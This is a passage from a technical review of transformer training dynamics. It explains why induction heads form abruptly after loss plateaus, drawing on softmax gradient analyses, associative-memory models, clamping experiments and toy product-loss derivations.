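In *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) traced similar jumps to softmax. They trained transformers on two-step tasks where the training signal covered only the final answer. In their main task, two quarters of each image contained handwritten digits and the other two contained clothing. If the digits matched, the model had to classify the garment at the top right, and otherwise the one at the bottom left.

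A model that ignores the digits and picks a garment at random can reach an accuracy of 40–55%. The transformers learned to do this, and their accuracy then stayed at that level, often for hundreds of passes through the training data. Accuracy eventually jumped in seven of ten runs, after 207 passes on average. The plateau resembles the stage when a model guesses among the context's labels before learning which one to copy. The stuck models represented both digits in every layer but did not combine them to work out which garment to classify. A convolutional network, an image model without attention, learned both steps at once.

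Hoffmann and colleagues found that the gradients for the query and key weights, which determine where a head attends, were about 3 to 10 times smaller than those for the value weights, which determine what it copies. They attributed this to attention being low and nearly uniform over the digits. A token's attention weight a changes with its score at a rate of a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the token has half of the attention but only 0.055 when it has 1/17.

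The same factor appears in Reddy's formula, where the slope for m near the origin contains 16/289, which is 1/17 times 16/17. The two explanations therefore overlap, and each group cites the other's work as pointing to a similar mechanism. But Reddy considers the essential element to be the chain of operations, each of which is useless without the others, while Hoffmann and colleagues consider it to be the way softmax shrinks gradients when attention is spread out.

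To test their explanation, Hoffmann and colleagues concentrated attention by lowering the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax, from 8 to 1/3. All ten runs then jumped, after 67 passes on average. NormSoftmax, an existing method that divides the scores by their standard deviation when this is small, reduced the average to 28 passes. Scaling up the small gradients also worked on the main task, but it failed in all four runs of a harder version in which the digits and garments could swap places. The researchers attribute this failure to the gradients coming mostly from the garments, since enlarging those does little to move attention to the digits.

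These experiments establish that softmax can prolong a plateau, but the evidence for induction heads is weaker. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on Chan and colleagues' handwritten characters. NormSoftmax raised the model's in-context accuracy and seemed to prevent runs in which the jump was small or missing. However, they ran each method only four times and did not examine the circuit.

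### Removing softmax

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, tested whether the plateau depends on softmax by training a one-layer transformer with linear attention, which uses the raw scores as weights. Their main task was to add each pair of neighboring numbers in a list, with sums wrapping around at 17. The loss still plateaued and then dropped abruptly, so a plateau can occur without softmax. During the plateau, the share of attention on the right positions rose gradually, much as m and p do in the table.

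They then gave new networks some of the weights from a finished run. Networks given the finished embeddings and attention learned the rest quickly and without a plateau, while those given the finished embeddings and output layer still had one. The formula gives a similar result, even though Reddy's account starts with the output. If p and m start at 5, the initial slope for c has magnitude 0.85, about 19 times the usual value, and there is no slow phase. If c starts at 5, the slow phase is shorter but still there. The comparison is loose, because the networks' task involves arithmetic and needs no induction circuit.

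Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, also found that in-context learning can appear abruptly without softmax. In their models it appeared abruptly or progressively, depending on how the network parametrized its keys and queries.

Softmax is therefore not necessary for a plateau. Linear attention still shares multiplication with Reddy's formula. The attention weights multiply the output weights, so neither has much effect while the other is near zero. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) derives the same pattern for a model with a single attention layer. Attention receives no signal until the output weights have started to align with the task, and after that the two reinforce each other. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for networks that start with very small weights.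 The query and key weights hardly move in the first stage because their gradient vanishes at the origin.

Softmax may still affect how sharp the change is. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) isolated the previous-token head's job by training a single attention layer to output the token before each position. With softmax, attention stayed uniform on small training sets and switched to the previous token at about 300 training sequences, where the loss dropped discontinuously. With linear attention, the layer first learned to average over the whole context, and the previous-token pattern then sharpened gradually as the training set grew.

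This discontinuous change occurs with only one attention layer, so it does not depend on the full chain of an induction circuit. It differs in kind from the change in Reddy's formula. Lavie and colleagues compared networks trained on different amounts of data, and their theory predicts the most probable attention pattern for each amount, not how long a network takes to learn it. They name a two-layer network, in which the previous-token head feeds an induction head, as the natural next step.

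## Induction heads as stored associations

Reddy's formula describes the induction circuit with three numbers, so it cannot represent a network that has learned to match some tokens and not others. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) treats each part of the circuit as a memory with many separate entries, one for each position or token. Training fills in the entries at different speeds, depending on how often the data contains an example of each.

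### How a matrix stores pairs

The outer product of two vectors v and u, written vuᵀ, is a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th component of v times the b-th component of u. If u has length 1, multiplying this matrix by u gives v, and multiplying it by any vector perpendicular to u gives zero. A sum of outer products can therefore store several pairs of vectors at once.

Suppose that a matrix has to return 3 for a fox and 8 for an owl. Let the animals' vectors be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the labels' vectors be v₃ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₈ = (0.8, −0.6). The memory is

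$$W = v_3\,u_{\text{fox}}^\top + v_8\,u_{\text{owl}}^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & -0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying W by the fox's vector gives the first column of W, which is v₃. The dot product of v₃ with each label's vector is 1 for the label 3 and 0 for the label 8. The two animals' vectors do not have to be exactly perpendicular. If their dot product were 0.1, multiplying W by the fox's vector would give v₃ + 0.1v₈, and the label 3 would still score higher, at 1 compared with 0.1 for the label 8.

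*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces the idea to Teuvo Kohonen's work in 1972 and cites a proof that such a matrix can store as many pairs as it has entries, up to logarithmic factors. Bietti and colleagues applied the idea to transformers by giving every token a random vector, usually with 128 components. Two such vectors typically have a dot product of about 1/√128, or 0.09. Multiplying a vector by a fixed random matrix produces a vector nearly perpendicular to the original, so one position can hold several distinguishable versions of the same token.

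Gradient descent builds memories of this kind without any special encouragement. If a matrix has to predict token k from token z, and the vectors for both stay fixed, a training step changes the matrix in proportion to

$$\sum_{z,k}P(z)\,\big[P(k\mid z)-\hat P(k\mid z)\big]\,o_k\,e_z^\top$$

Here e is a token's input vector, o is its output vector, P is a frequency in the data and P̂ is the model's prediction. Each step strengthens the pairs the model underestimates and weakens those it overestimates. The factor P(z) makes the steps larger for common tokens, which is one way token frequencies can affect what a network learns first.

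### The three memories of the circuit

To see each memory clearly, Bietti and colleagues froze most of a two-layer transformer at its random starting values and trained only a few matrices. The frozen weights of the previous-token head turn a token's vector e into a second version, f. Those of the induction head turn e into a third version, g. With τ_t as the vector for position t, the circuit needs three memories:

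$$W_{\text{prev}}=\sum_{t\ge2}\tau_t\,\tau_{t-1}^\top,\qquad W_{\text{match}}=\sum_a e_a\,f_a^\top,\qquad W_{\text{out}}=\sum_a o_a\,g_a^\top$$

In the sequence "A B C A", the previous-position memory W_prev brings f_A to B's position. The matching memory W_match pairs f_A with e_A at the last position, and the output memory W_out uses the fetched g_B to raise the logit for B.

Multiplying the three matrices by p, m and c gives the strengths in Reddy's formula. But a real network can learn some terms of a sum better than others. For example, it can attend to the previous token at position 10 but not at position 200, or match one letter but not another.

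A fourth trained matrix, in a feed-forward layer after the second attention layer, can store which token usually follows each token. A feed-forward layer processes each position separately, so it can use only the information already at that position.

### Shakespeare with altered letters

Bietti and colleagues measured how often each of 65 characters follows each other one in a small Shakespeare corpus, then generated 256-character training sequences with those frequencies. The exceptions were a few trigger characters in each sequence, each of which was always followed by the same character throughout that sequence. For example, z might follow every t in one sequence, and k might follow every t in the next. The network can predict what follows other characters from their usual frequencies, but it can only predict what follows a trigger by looking back at what followed it earlier in the sequence.

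A standard two-layer transformer predicted these successors with over 99% accuracy from the trigger's second occurrence onward when the triggers were the same characters throughout training. Accuracy was 95% when each sequence had its own randomly chosen triggers. A one-layer transformer reached only about 55%. That is far above the 1.5% expected from picking one of 65 characters at random, presumably because a trigger's successor tends to be unusually common in its sequence.

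The attention patterns also depended on whether the triggers were fixed or random. With fixed triggers, the induction head responded only to those characters, as it would if its matching memory had entries only for them. With random triggers, it responded to any repeated character. Most repeated characters were not triggers, so the network then had to select between copying and relying on the usual frequencies.

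### Why the output memory comes first

Before the attention layers have learned anything, the induction head averages over the whole context. This average gives poor predictions, but it is enough to train the output memory because it always includes the correct token.

Every sequence in which the right answer is z already contains a z, because z followed the trigger earlier. If the trigger occurred once before, z makes up about 1/256 more of the characters in these contexts than in others. Characters unrelated to the answer are equally common in both groups and cancel out. A training step therefore adds the pair of o_z and g_z to the output memory. Bietti and colleagues estimated such a step from samples and found that a few tens of thousands of tokens were enough to extract a useful signal.

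This is the token-by-token version of Reddy's guessing phase. The model cannot learn the attention memories in the same way, because fetching B is as likely to lower B's logit as to raise it when the output weights are random.

Bietti and colleagues tested the order in which the memories are learned by freezing some of the matrices for the first 300 training steps. They used five random triggers per sequence, removed the feed-forward layer and trained the model only to predict the tokens that follow the triggers. To measure each memory, they counted how many of its intended pairs had the correct partner scored highest.

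The two attention memories learned nothing while the output memory was frozen. The output memory, trained alone, learned the right pairs even though the network's accuracy stayed low. The matching memory was easier to learn with the previous-position memory frozen than the other way round, although training both together seemed to help. This agrees with the order c, m, p in Reddy's formula, which runs backwards from the output.

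The frozen weights do not seem to explain this result. Bietti and colleagues also trained a more ordinary network, with all weights trainable and a nonlinear feed-forward layer, and the memories developed similarly. With four heads per layer, though, only one first-layer head became a previous-token head, while several second-layer heads performed induction together. This makes it much harder to assign each memory to one matrix.

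### Three gradient steps

Bietti and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified setting, one gradient step on each memory is enough to store the right associations. The steps have to come in the same backward order.

The first step fills the output memory as described above. At the second step, the first layer still averages over all tokens up to each position, so the average at B's position includes A, while averages at positions before A do not. Since the output memory can now identify B as the answer, the gradient favors attention from the final A to a position whose average includes A, which stores the match between e_A and f_A.

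Predictions remain close to chance even then. Every position from the first A onward has some A in its average, so the induction head attends to all of them, and the network is likely to predict A itself. The third step fixes this because the gradient increases attention from position t to t − 1, since the token at t is the answer when the trigger is at t − 1. Large steps can then concentrate this attention as much as needed.

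The proof assumes a single trigger that occurs exactly twice, equally common characters, unlimited data, and vectors with enough dimensions to be nearly perpendicular. It omits the feed-forward layer, gives the second attention layer separate inputs for its queries and keys, and replaces that layer's softmax with a linear approximation in the third step.

The assumption about vocabulary size matters most for comparing the proof with the experiments. With N characters and contexts of length T, the signal in the second step is of order 1/T, but the proof bounds one of the errors only by T/N, so the guarantee requires N to be much larger than T². In the experiments, N was 65 and T was 256, so N was far below T². Bietti and colleagues say a finer analysis could tighten the bound. As it stands, the theorem explains how the backward order can work, but it does not cover the networks in which they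 observed it.

*Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) drops two of the idealizations by analyzing training with limited data and overlapping vectors. However, it studies how a one-layer transformer recalls facts, and we don't yet have the same result for induction heads.

### What slows each memory

In the joint runs, the network learned the usual character pairs quickly and the induction circuit later. It learned the circuit even more slowly when the data had fewer triggers, used rarer characters as fixed triggers, or drew new triggers for each sequence. Bietti and colleagues used the sixth to tenth most common characters as the rare triggers, so these were still far from the rarest in the text.

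The recall scores suggest that the changes act on different memories. With few or rare triggers, the output memory forms slowly because the data contains fewer successors to learn from. With random triggers, mainly the attention memories form slowly, because any character can be a trigger and the matching memory needs an entry for each. Bietti and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. They also tested the matching memory only on the triggers in use, which is easier than recalling every character, so the comparison for that memory somewhat favors fixed triggers.

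More possible triggers slow the circuit's formation, even though more classes made Reddy's network more likely to copy. In Reddy's basic task, more classes slow memorization, which competes with copying. In the task with triggers, the successors change from one sequence to the next, so there is no fixed answer to memorize, and additional triggers only add to what the matching memory must store.

The number of dimensions matters too. Reddy's 1,024 class vectors had only 63 components, so they could not all be close to perpendicular. Summing the outer products of that many random vectors with themselves gives roughly a multiple of the identity matrix, which matches any vector with itself, even one that never occurred in training. This may partly explain why Reddy's network could copy labels for new classes. The 65 characters have 128 dimensions to spread out in, so learning to match t does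 almost nothing to help match k.

The distribution of successors also matters. Bietti and colleagues trained some networks with uniformly random successors and others with successors drawn from the usual Shakespeare frequencies. The networks trained on random successors did well on test sequences with either kind of successor. The others did worse when the successors were unusual, and their output and matching memories were less complete. When h follows t in a training sequence, for example, the feed-forward layer already predicts it, which leaves little error for the induction circuit to learn from. The previous-position memory developed about equally well in both groups.

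Later work has studied such effects in single memories. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) describes an analysis in which token frequencies and overlaps between vectors affect how a memory learns and how much its associations interfere with each other.

### Late positions

The training data also affects the previous-position memory. In the freezing experiments, this memory learned the first 64 positions much faster than later ones. The model can find a trigger's successor by attending only to the trigger's first occurrence, which is usually early in the sequence, so late positions get little training.

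Wang and Sato (2025) pointed out in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* that the three-step proof already implies this weakness. The strength of the association between positions t and t − 1 is proportional to the probability that the trigger first occurs at t − 1, divided by t. Even if a trigger were as likely to first occur at position 199 as at position 9, the association for t = 200 would be one-twentieth as strong as the one for t = 10.

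Wang and Sato trained networks on sequences of 256 tokens. When each absolute position had its own vector, as in Bietti and colleagues' design, the first layer failed to attend to the previous token at most positions beyond 128. The network would therefore miss a trigger that first appeared in the second half of a sequence. Wang and Sato then used relative positions, which encode "one token back" the same way everywhere. With this change, examples from all positions trained the same associations, and the network stored over 90% of them.

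With relative positions, the memory in this design links each token's vector to "one token back", so it has no entry for a token that never occurred in training. The previous-token head avoids this limitation when positions are absolute, because it then does not depend on which tokens are present.

Wang and Sato also worked out how such a network combines copying with its usual frequencies. When p and m are large and the last token is q, the logit of a candidate v is approximately

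$$\ln \pi(v\mid q)+c\cdot\frac{\text{number of times } v \text{ followed } q \text{ in the context}}{\text{number of times any token followed } q \text{ in the context}}$$

where π is the frequency stored in the feed-forward layer. Suppose that h usually follows t half of the time and z follows it once in a thousand. If z has followed every t in the current sequence, the network still prefers h unless c exceeds ln 500, or about 6.2. A circuit can thus attend to the right place and have no visible effect on the top prediction.

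The formula also predicts that when a context contains conflicting pairs, the more frequent one tends to determine the output. Wang and Sato found this pattern in a network trained on pairs of capitals and countries. As they repeated one of two new pairings more often in the prompt, the network produced it more often, and it became the more common output once the two pairings appeared about equally often.

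### When a common token interrupts the pattern

In Bietti and colleagues' data, a trigger's successor never varies within a sequence. In natural text it can vary, because a generic word such as "the" can follow almost any preposition. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) added a generic token to the Shakespeare task. After each trigger, the sequence's own successor appeared half of the time, and the same generic token appeared the other half.

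The network learned to predict the generic token within a few steps, and the induction head developed more slowly afterwards. The second feed-forward layer stored the link from trigger to generic token, while the induction head attended only to positions where the real successor had followed the trigger. With that feed-forward layer removed, the network predicted the real successor with a probability of about 0.98, even though the generic token was the answer in half of its training examples.

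A proposed explanation is that the feed-forward layer receives a much clearer signal at the start, because the trigger is at the current position, while the attention layer receives an average over the context. A proof for a simplified one-layer network with the previous token's identity built in shows that the feed-forward layer can learn the generic token from a number of samples that barely grows with vocabulary size, while the attention layer's output weights need a number roughly proportional to vocabulary size. Once the feed-forward layer accounts for the generic token, the next gradient step on attention favors the real successor.

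Frequent noise therefore doesn't have to corrupt the induction head if another part of the network can learn to predict it. How much these simpler predictions delay the circuit's formation is a separate question.

Chen, Bruna and Bietti saw a similar sequence in Pythia-1B, a language model with public snapshots from throughout its training. Given sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", it consistently predicted "the" from about step 10 to step 1,000. It began to favor the right name after about 2,000 steps. This task needs several kinds of attention head, so we cannot infer from the parallel when the model's induction heads formed.

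### Proofs that train one layer at a time

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, described Bietti and colleagues' argument as heuristic and gave a full convergence proof for a related task. In this task, each sequence has its own table of probabilities for which token follows which, and the network has to estimate the last token's row by averaging over the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences. The proof requires contexts much longer than the vocabulary size, the reverse of the earlier requirement.

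They trained the first attention layer before the second. This is compatible with the backward order because their network starts with a correct output map and a small positive matching strength, so c and m are both above zero from the beginning. In Reddy's formula, p can start growing under those conditions alone. The first layer's gradient in the proof is likewise proportional to the initial matching strength.

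The proof adds a precise account of what the previous-token head learns from. For a token at position i, the gradient toward attending to position j depends on

$$g_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{a,b}\frac{\pi(b\mid a)}{\mu(b)}\,P(s_j=a,\;s_i=b)\right]-1$$

where π(b | a) is the probability that b follows a in that sequence, μ(b) is how common b is, and the average runs over sequences. For the preceding position, g equals a standard measure of how much two tokens reveal about each other, the χ² mutual information. Earlier tokens affect the current one only through its predecessor, so the signal for them is weaker.

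For example, in a sequence built from two letters, where each letter repeats the last with probability 0.9, the signal is 0.64 for the preceding position and 0.51 for the one before that. If the letters are independent, both signals are zero. The first layer can therefore learn to look back only if neighboring tokens depend on each other. In sequences of item-label pairs, each label depends on its item but the items are independent. According to the proof, attention from each label should shift to its item, while attention from each item should stay spread evenly over everything before it.

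Training one layer at a time makes the mathematics manageable but imposes the order of learning. Muşat and colleagues avoid this in their proof by using ordinary gradient flow. In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) kept the stages but found that they might occur naturally because they converge at different speeds. Their network has several first-layer heads and handles sequences in which each token depends on more than one earlier token. A feed-forward layer first selects which earlier positions to compare, then each relevant head learns to copy from one of them, and finally the matching strength grows. The first stage converges exponentially fast, the second polynomially and the third only logarithmically. When they trained all the parts together, they got similar results.

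The selection stage also determines how long a match the circuit requires. If all combinations of tokens are equally common, the network chooses the set of positions S with the largest value of

$$\ln I(S)-|S|\ln d$$

where I(S) is the χ² mutual information between those positions and the next token, |S| is the number of positions and d is the vocabulary size. Matching on one more token is worthwhile only if it multiplies the information by more than d, because longer matches occur less often in a context of limited length. The network may therefore ignore a token that does influence the next one. That fits Scherlis's finding that matching on a second token added comparatively little to a trained induction head, although the token combinations in natural text are far from equally common.

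## Holding parts of the circuit fixed during training

If the parts of an induction circuit delay each other's learning, a network that starts with one part finished should learn the rest sooner. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this one part at a time by supplying the finished version from the first training step. Bietti and colleagues had instead frozen some of their network's memories in an untrained state.

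### Two characters and a query

Each training sequence had two labeled Omniglot characters, followed by a query that repeated one of them. The main setup had K = 50 characters with one drawing each and L = 5 labels. Each character's label changed at random from one sequence to the next, so memorizing it did not help.

The network could still have memorized whole sequences, since the training data contained only 78,400 different ones. To check, Singh and colleagues tested it on 100 new characters and on pairs of labels that never occurred together in training. The network was a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no feed-forward layers. It was small enough that a training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

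Accuracy first rose to 50% and levelled off. Guessing among all five labels would give 20%, so the network had learned to guess only between the two labels in the context. It gave both about the same probability, which corresponds to a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. The loss then dropped abruptly to almost zero, and accuracy reached 99.99%. The network also did well on the new characters and label pairs, so it had learned a general way of copying. Reddy's network followed the same course, but with eight labels to guess from instead of two.

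### Clamping

Deleting a head from a trained network shows whether the network needs that head now. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this does not establish that forming the circuit caused the ability to develop. The smeared keys that Olsson and colleagues built into their models were better evidence, because they changed what the network had to learn.

Singh and colleagues turned this idea into a general method called clamping, inspired by optogenetics, a technique neuroscientists use to control chosen neurons with light. They set the result of one computation to its finished form from the start of training and let gradient descent learn everything else. If the loss still plateaus and then drops, the remaining parts must depend on each other. If it falls smoothly from the start, probably only one part remains to be learned.

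Singh and colleagues fixed parts of the circuit by clamping activations, which are the attention patterns and vectors that the network computes for each input. Copying weights from a finished network turned out to be misleading, because a second layer given a finished first layer learned much faster if both came from the same random starting values. The first layer can write the preceding token into many different sets of directions in the residual stream, and the second layer has to read from the same ones. The network they clamped had only one working head in its second layer, which was enough to produce the abrupt drop.

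### From five clamps to three subcircuits

The first experiments fixed the attention of the previous-token head. Forcing one first-layer head to attend entirely to the preceding token from the first training step hardly changed the loss curve. Fixing several heads this way also made little difference, but fixing all eight slowed learning severely, possibly because some first-layer heads normally help with copying.

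Next they also supplied the information that a finished previous-token head would fetch. On "fox 3, owl 8, fox", the second layer computed its attention from "fox fox, 3 owl, fox", which replaces every token except the first and last with the one before it, but still took the labels from the original sequence. The loss still dropped abruptly, but the drop now lasted about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000.

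They then fixed the second-layer head's attention entirely on the correct label. The network only had to learn to turn the label it received into the right output, and the loss fell smoothly along an exponential curve.

In the reverse clamp, Singh and colleagues supplied the copying and left the network to learn where to attend. They used the head's attention scores for the two labels directly as those labels' output logits, and ruled out all other labels. The loss plateaued briefly, then fell over about 50,000 iterations. Finding the right label must therefore involve at least two parts that depend on each other. When they also supplied the first layer's work, the network only had to learn the comparison between query and keys, and the loss curve came closer to an exponential.

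From this they concluded that three subcircuits mainly determine the drop:

- The previous-token subcircuit attends to the preceding token and copies it forward.
- The matching subcircuit compares the query with those copies.
- The copying subcircuit turns the attended label into the output.

These correspond closely to the strengths p, m and c. The evidence is best for copying, which the model clearly learns smoothly when the other two are in place. None of the five clamps leaves only the previous-token subcircuit to learn, so the claim that the model learns it smoothly is an inference.

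The result for attention alone does not fit Reddy's formula very well. With N = 8 and L = 32, the formula predicts that if p is held at 5 from the start, the right label gets half of the query's attention after about 30 units of time, compared with 98 in the original run. In the real network, perfect attention to the preceding token barely helped. The formula probably exaggerates the benefit because it assumes that the fetched item ends up where the second layer can read it. The network also has to learn to put the item there, and the drop became much sharper once Singh and colleagues built in that step. Their clamp also kept each fetched item separate from the label it belongs to, which makes the second layer's task a little easier than in an ordinary network.

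Muşat and colleagues trained only the three parameters that make up the induction circuit in their simplified network and held the other 16 at zero. The circuit formed just as abruptly as when all 19 were trained, and slightly sooner, so those three parameters are enough to produce the drop in loss in that network.

Singh and colleagues also tried attention patterns that were only partly right, this time with the other second-layer heads active. As they shifted attention from the right label toward the wrong one, the loss still fell smoothly but more slowly. With an even split, the clamped head was useless, and the network went through its usual plateau while the other heads trained. But when the clamped head attended only to the wrong label, the loss fell smoothly again. The network had learned to copy both labels from the context and then subtract the wrong one.

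They sometimes saw such "anti-induction" heads form without any clamp when there were only two labels. Every context then contains both labels, so L = N. Under the same condition, Reddy's formula has a saddle at the origin and a second descent direction, with m and c both negative. The match is suggestive, but this second solution is a poor one in Reddy's formula, whereas the clamped network solved the task with it.

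### A product of three factors

To explain why parts that learn smoothly alone should produce a plateau together, Singh and colleagues used a toy loss. The network has to learn three vectors u, v and w, but training only measures the error in their product:

$$\text{loss}=\frac12\sum_{i,j,k}\left(u^*_i v^*_j w^*_k-u_i v_j w_k\right)^2$$

The starred vectors are the targets. If each vector has only one component and every target is 1, this becomes

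$$\text{loss}=\tfrac12\,(1-uvw)^2,\qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial u}=-(1-uvw)\,vw$$

The slope for u contains the product vw. If v and w are both 0.1, u learns about 100 times more slowly than it would if both were 1.

The table shows the results of gradient descent with very small steps, as in the earlier example. Each learned factor starts at 0.1, and each fixed factor stays at 1.

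| Time | Loss, all three learning | Loss, one fixed | Loss, two fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.499 | 0.490 | 0.405 |
| 1 | 0.499 | 0.433 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.208 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.497 | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.495 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 6 | 0.485 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 8 | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 9 | 0.170 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With two factors fixed, the third closes the same fraction of its remaining distance to the target in each unit of time, so the loss falls exponentially. With one fixed, the loss drops after a short delay. When all three are trained, the loss falls by less than 3% in the first six units of time and then almost to zero in the next four. The clamped networks showed the same progression.

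When all three factors are trained, the length of the plateau depends heavily on their starting values. Starting them at 0.01 instead of 0.1 delays the drop to roughly 100 units of time. With one factor fixed, the same change adds only about 2.3 units.

Singh and colleagues proved that the origin is a saddle point. All the first derivatives are zero there, and with three factors the second derivatives are too, so the standard test for a saddle is inconclusive and they looked at small steps instead. Moving each factor a distance ε towards its target lowers the loss by about ε³, and reversing the sign of one factor raises it by about as much. With two factors the change is about ε², which is much larger when ε is small. Each additional factor makes the region around the origin flatter and harder to leave.

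This model is even simpler than Reddy's. It has no softmax and treats the three factors as interchangeable, so it cannot explain why copying would start before matching. It also has no equivalent of guessing, which gets c started in Reddy's formula. The product loss is best read as describing the plateau at 50%, after the network has learned to guess.

### More classes and more labels

Singh and colleagues then used the clamps to find out which part of the circuit a change in the data affects. In the ordinary network, increasing either the number of classes or the number of labels delayed the drop. To separate the causes, they varied these numbers while the network had only matching or only copying left to learn.

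Increasing the number of classes slowed only matching, while increasing the number of labels considerably slowed only copying. Supplying only the previous-token subcircuit would not have revealed this, because matching and copying then develop together and increasing either number delays both. The clamps that isolated the subcircuits gave the same results with other random starting values. The effects on timing were mostly the same too, although in some ordinary runs learning took no longer with 15 labels than with 10.

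The effect of class count looks like the opposite of Reddy's result, where more classes favored the circuit. Memorized answers cannot help here, as with the random triggers in Bietti and colleagues' task, so a larger K only makes matching harder. This experiment also measures how long a network takes to learn copying, whereas Reddy's measures which solution the network ends up with. More classes could slow the learning of copying in both tasks and still favor copying in Reddy's, as long as they slow memorization more.

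The label result also conflicts with Reddy's formula. In the formula, going from 5 to 15 labels with N = 2 steepens the initial slope for c from 0.12 to 0.17, so copying should start sooner. But the formula uses a single number c for all labels, which treats learning to copy one label as learning to copy them all. In the associative-memory account, the output memory needs a separate entry for each label. Going from 5 to 15 labels makes each one the correct answer in a third as many sequences, which can easily outweigh the steeper initial slope.

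Singh and colleagues suggest that this could matter when developers choose a language model's vocabulary. A larger vocabulary packs more text into each context but might delay induction heads by making copying harder. They did not test this on language models. A theoretical result in *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data* (2024) similarly implies that the number of samples a transformer needs to learn to output the previous token is proportional to context length times vocabulary size. That task is related to, but different from, copying a label that a second-layer head has already found.

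In a follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) raised the class count much further, to 12,800 with 20 drawings each, and again changed the labels in every sequence. The network got stuck on a long plateau, but it learned quickly once the researchers gave it the trained second layer and output weights of a network that had learned with fixed labels. Those weights supply most of the matching and copying, which larger counts slow down. Clamping weights worked here because the first layer could still adapt to what the second layer could read.

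### How much progress measures can show

Singh and colleagues object that progress measures like Reddy's, which come from snapshots of an ordinary training run, are only correlational. A quantity may rise with accuracy without influencing how the network learns.

Suppose we want to know how quickly u can learn in the toy loss. A progress measure could take each snapshot from the run in which all three factors learn, replace v and w with their targets, and compute the loss. This loss falls from 0.405 at the start to 0.28 at time 6. When v and w are fixed at their targets throughout training, u reaches the same loss in about 0.2 units of time. The measure makes u look slow because u's learning in the ordinary run was held up by v and w, which were still learning too.

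The same thing happened in the transformer. Singh and colleagues took snapshots of an ordinary run, gave each one perfect attention to the right label, and measured the remaining loss. This loss correctly showed that copying develops earlier than the rest of the circuit. But it dropped abruptly, whereas the model learned copying smoothly when that was the only part left to learn.

The objection weakens one possible reading of Reddy's curves. Attention to the preceding token and attention to the correct label both rose at the jump, but that does not mean that either is intrinsically slow or abrupt to learn. The objection weakens the main conclusions much less, because Reddy also changed what the networks could learn and trained them again. Fixing r, the query's general preference for labels, at 0 is close to a clamp. Setting L = N is a less specific intervention than a clamp because it changed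 the data instead of a single computation.

Singh and colleagues describe their subcircuits as different from Reddy's, but the two divisions of the circuit differ mainly in how much of the computation they assign to the first layer.

Each training step with clamping takes about three times as much computation as evaluating a snapshot, although clamped networks need fewer steps. The researcher also has to know what the finished computation looks like, which is harder in a large model. Researchers can also intervene by changing the data. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes work by Wang and Murfet, who could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads in a language model with 3 million parameters by giving certain tokens more or less weight during training.

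### Why several heads form

With all eight second-layer heads available, most became induction heads to some degree. The strongest could solve 98% of the training sequences alone. Deleting it from the full network lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the weaker heads together could perform nearly as well. Deleting any other single head had almost no visible effect. A researcher who tested heads only by deleting them one at a time could wrongly conclude that most were doing nothing.

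The extra heads sped up training. Singh and colleagues trained the network eight times with only one second-layer head active, using a different head each time. Every version learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the full network. The head that learned fastest alone also became the strongest in the full network, as if the heads were competing to reduce the loss. This relationship held only loosely across five sets of starting values.

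The first layer was redundant too. It had three previous-token heads, and some second-layer heads could use more than one of them. The other five first-layer heads mainly helped with copying. Removing those five while preserving the second layer's attention patterns reduced accuracy to 34%, so copying in this network also depended on the first layer.

It is hard to predict which heads will form the induction circuit. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a three-layer network with one head per layer, where any two of the three heads can form an induction circuit. The circuit with the largest initial weights did not reliably become the one the network learned. Heads that perform induction early in training can also stop doing so later. In OLMoE, an open language model, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that the two most selective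 induction heads at formation attended to the right token 165 and 156 times as strongly as a uniform baseline. By the end of training, those figures had fallen to 3 and 1, and other heads were performing induction.

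## Context length, repetition and the time to formation

The clamping experiments show which parts of the circuit delay each other, but not how the plateau's length depends on the data. More item-label pairs in the context should lengthen the plateau, because untrained attention then spreads over more tokens and gives each one less weight. Muşat and colleagues used a simplified transformer to derive how much longer it becomes. Zucchet and colleagues did the same for a simpler attention task, and measured how much repetition shortens the plateau.

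### Nineteen numbers

In the simplified transformer of Muşat and colleagues, each attention layer appends its output to the residual stream as extra dimensions instead of adding it, so the output cannot overlap with what is already there. One matrix per layer determines where the head attends, the head copies whole vectors unchanged, and a final matrix produces the output. The items and labels in each sequence are new random vectors with D components. The network must output the correct label's vector, and the loss is the squared distance from that vector.

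Each item also has a random position vector, again new for each sequence, and its label has the same vector with the two halves swapped. If the item's position vector is (0.3, −1.2, 0.8, 0.5), the label's is (0.8, 0.5, 0.3, −1.2). The network therefore can't learn to attend to fixed positions, but it can learn to find a label's item by swapping the halves of the label's vector.

With D = 32, the network has 28,672 weights. Muşat and colleagues proved that training can change them in only 19 independent ways if the weights start at zero and each step uses the average gradient over all possible sequences.

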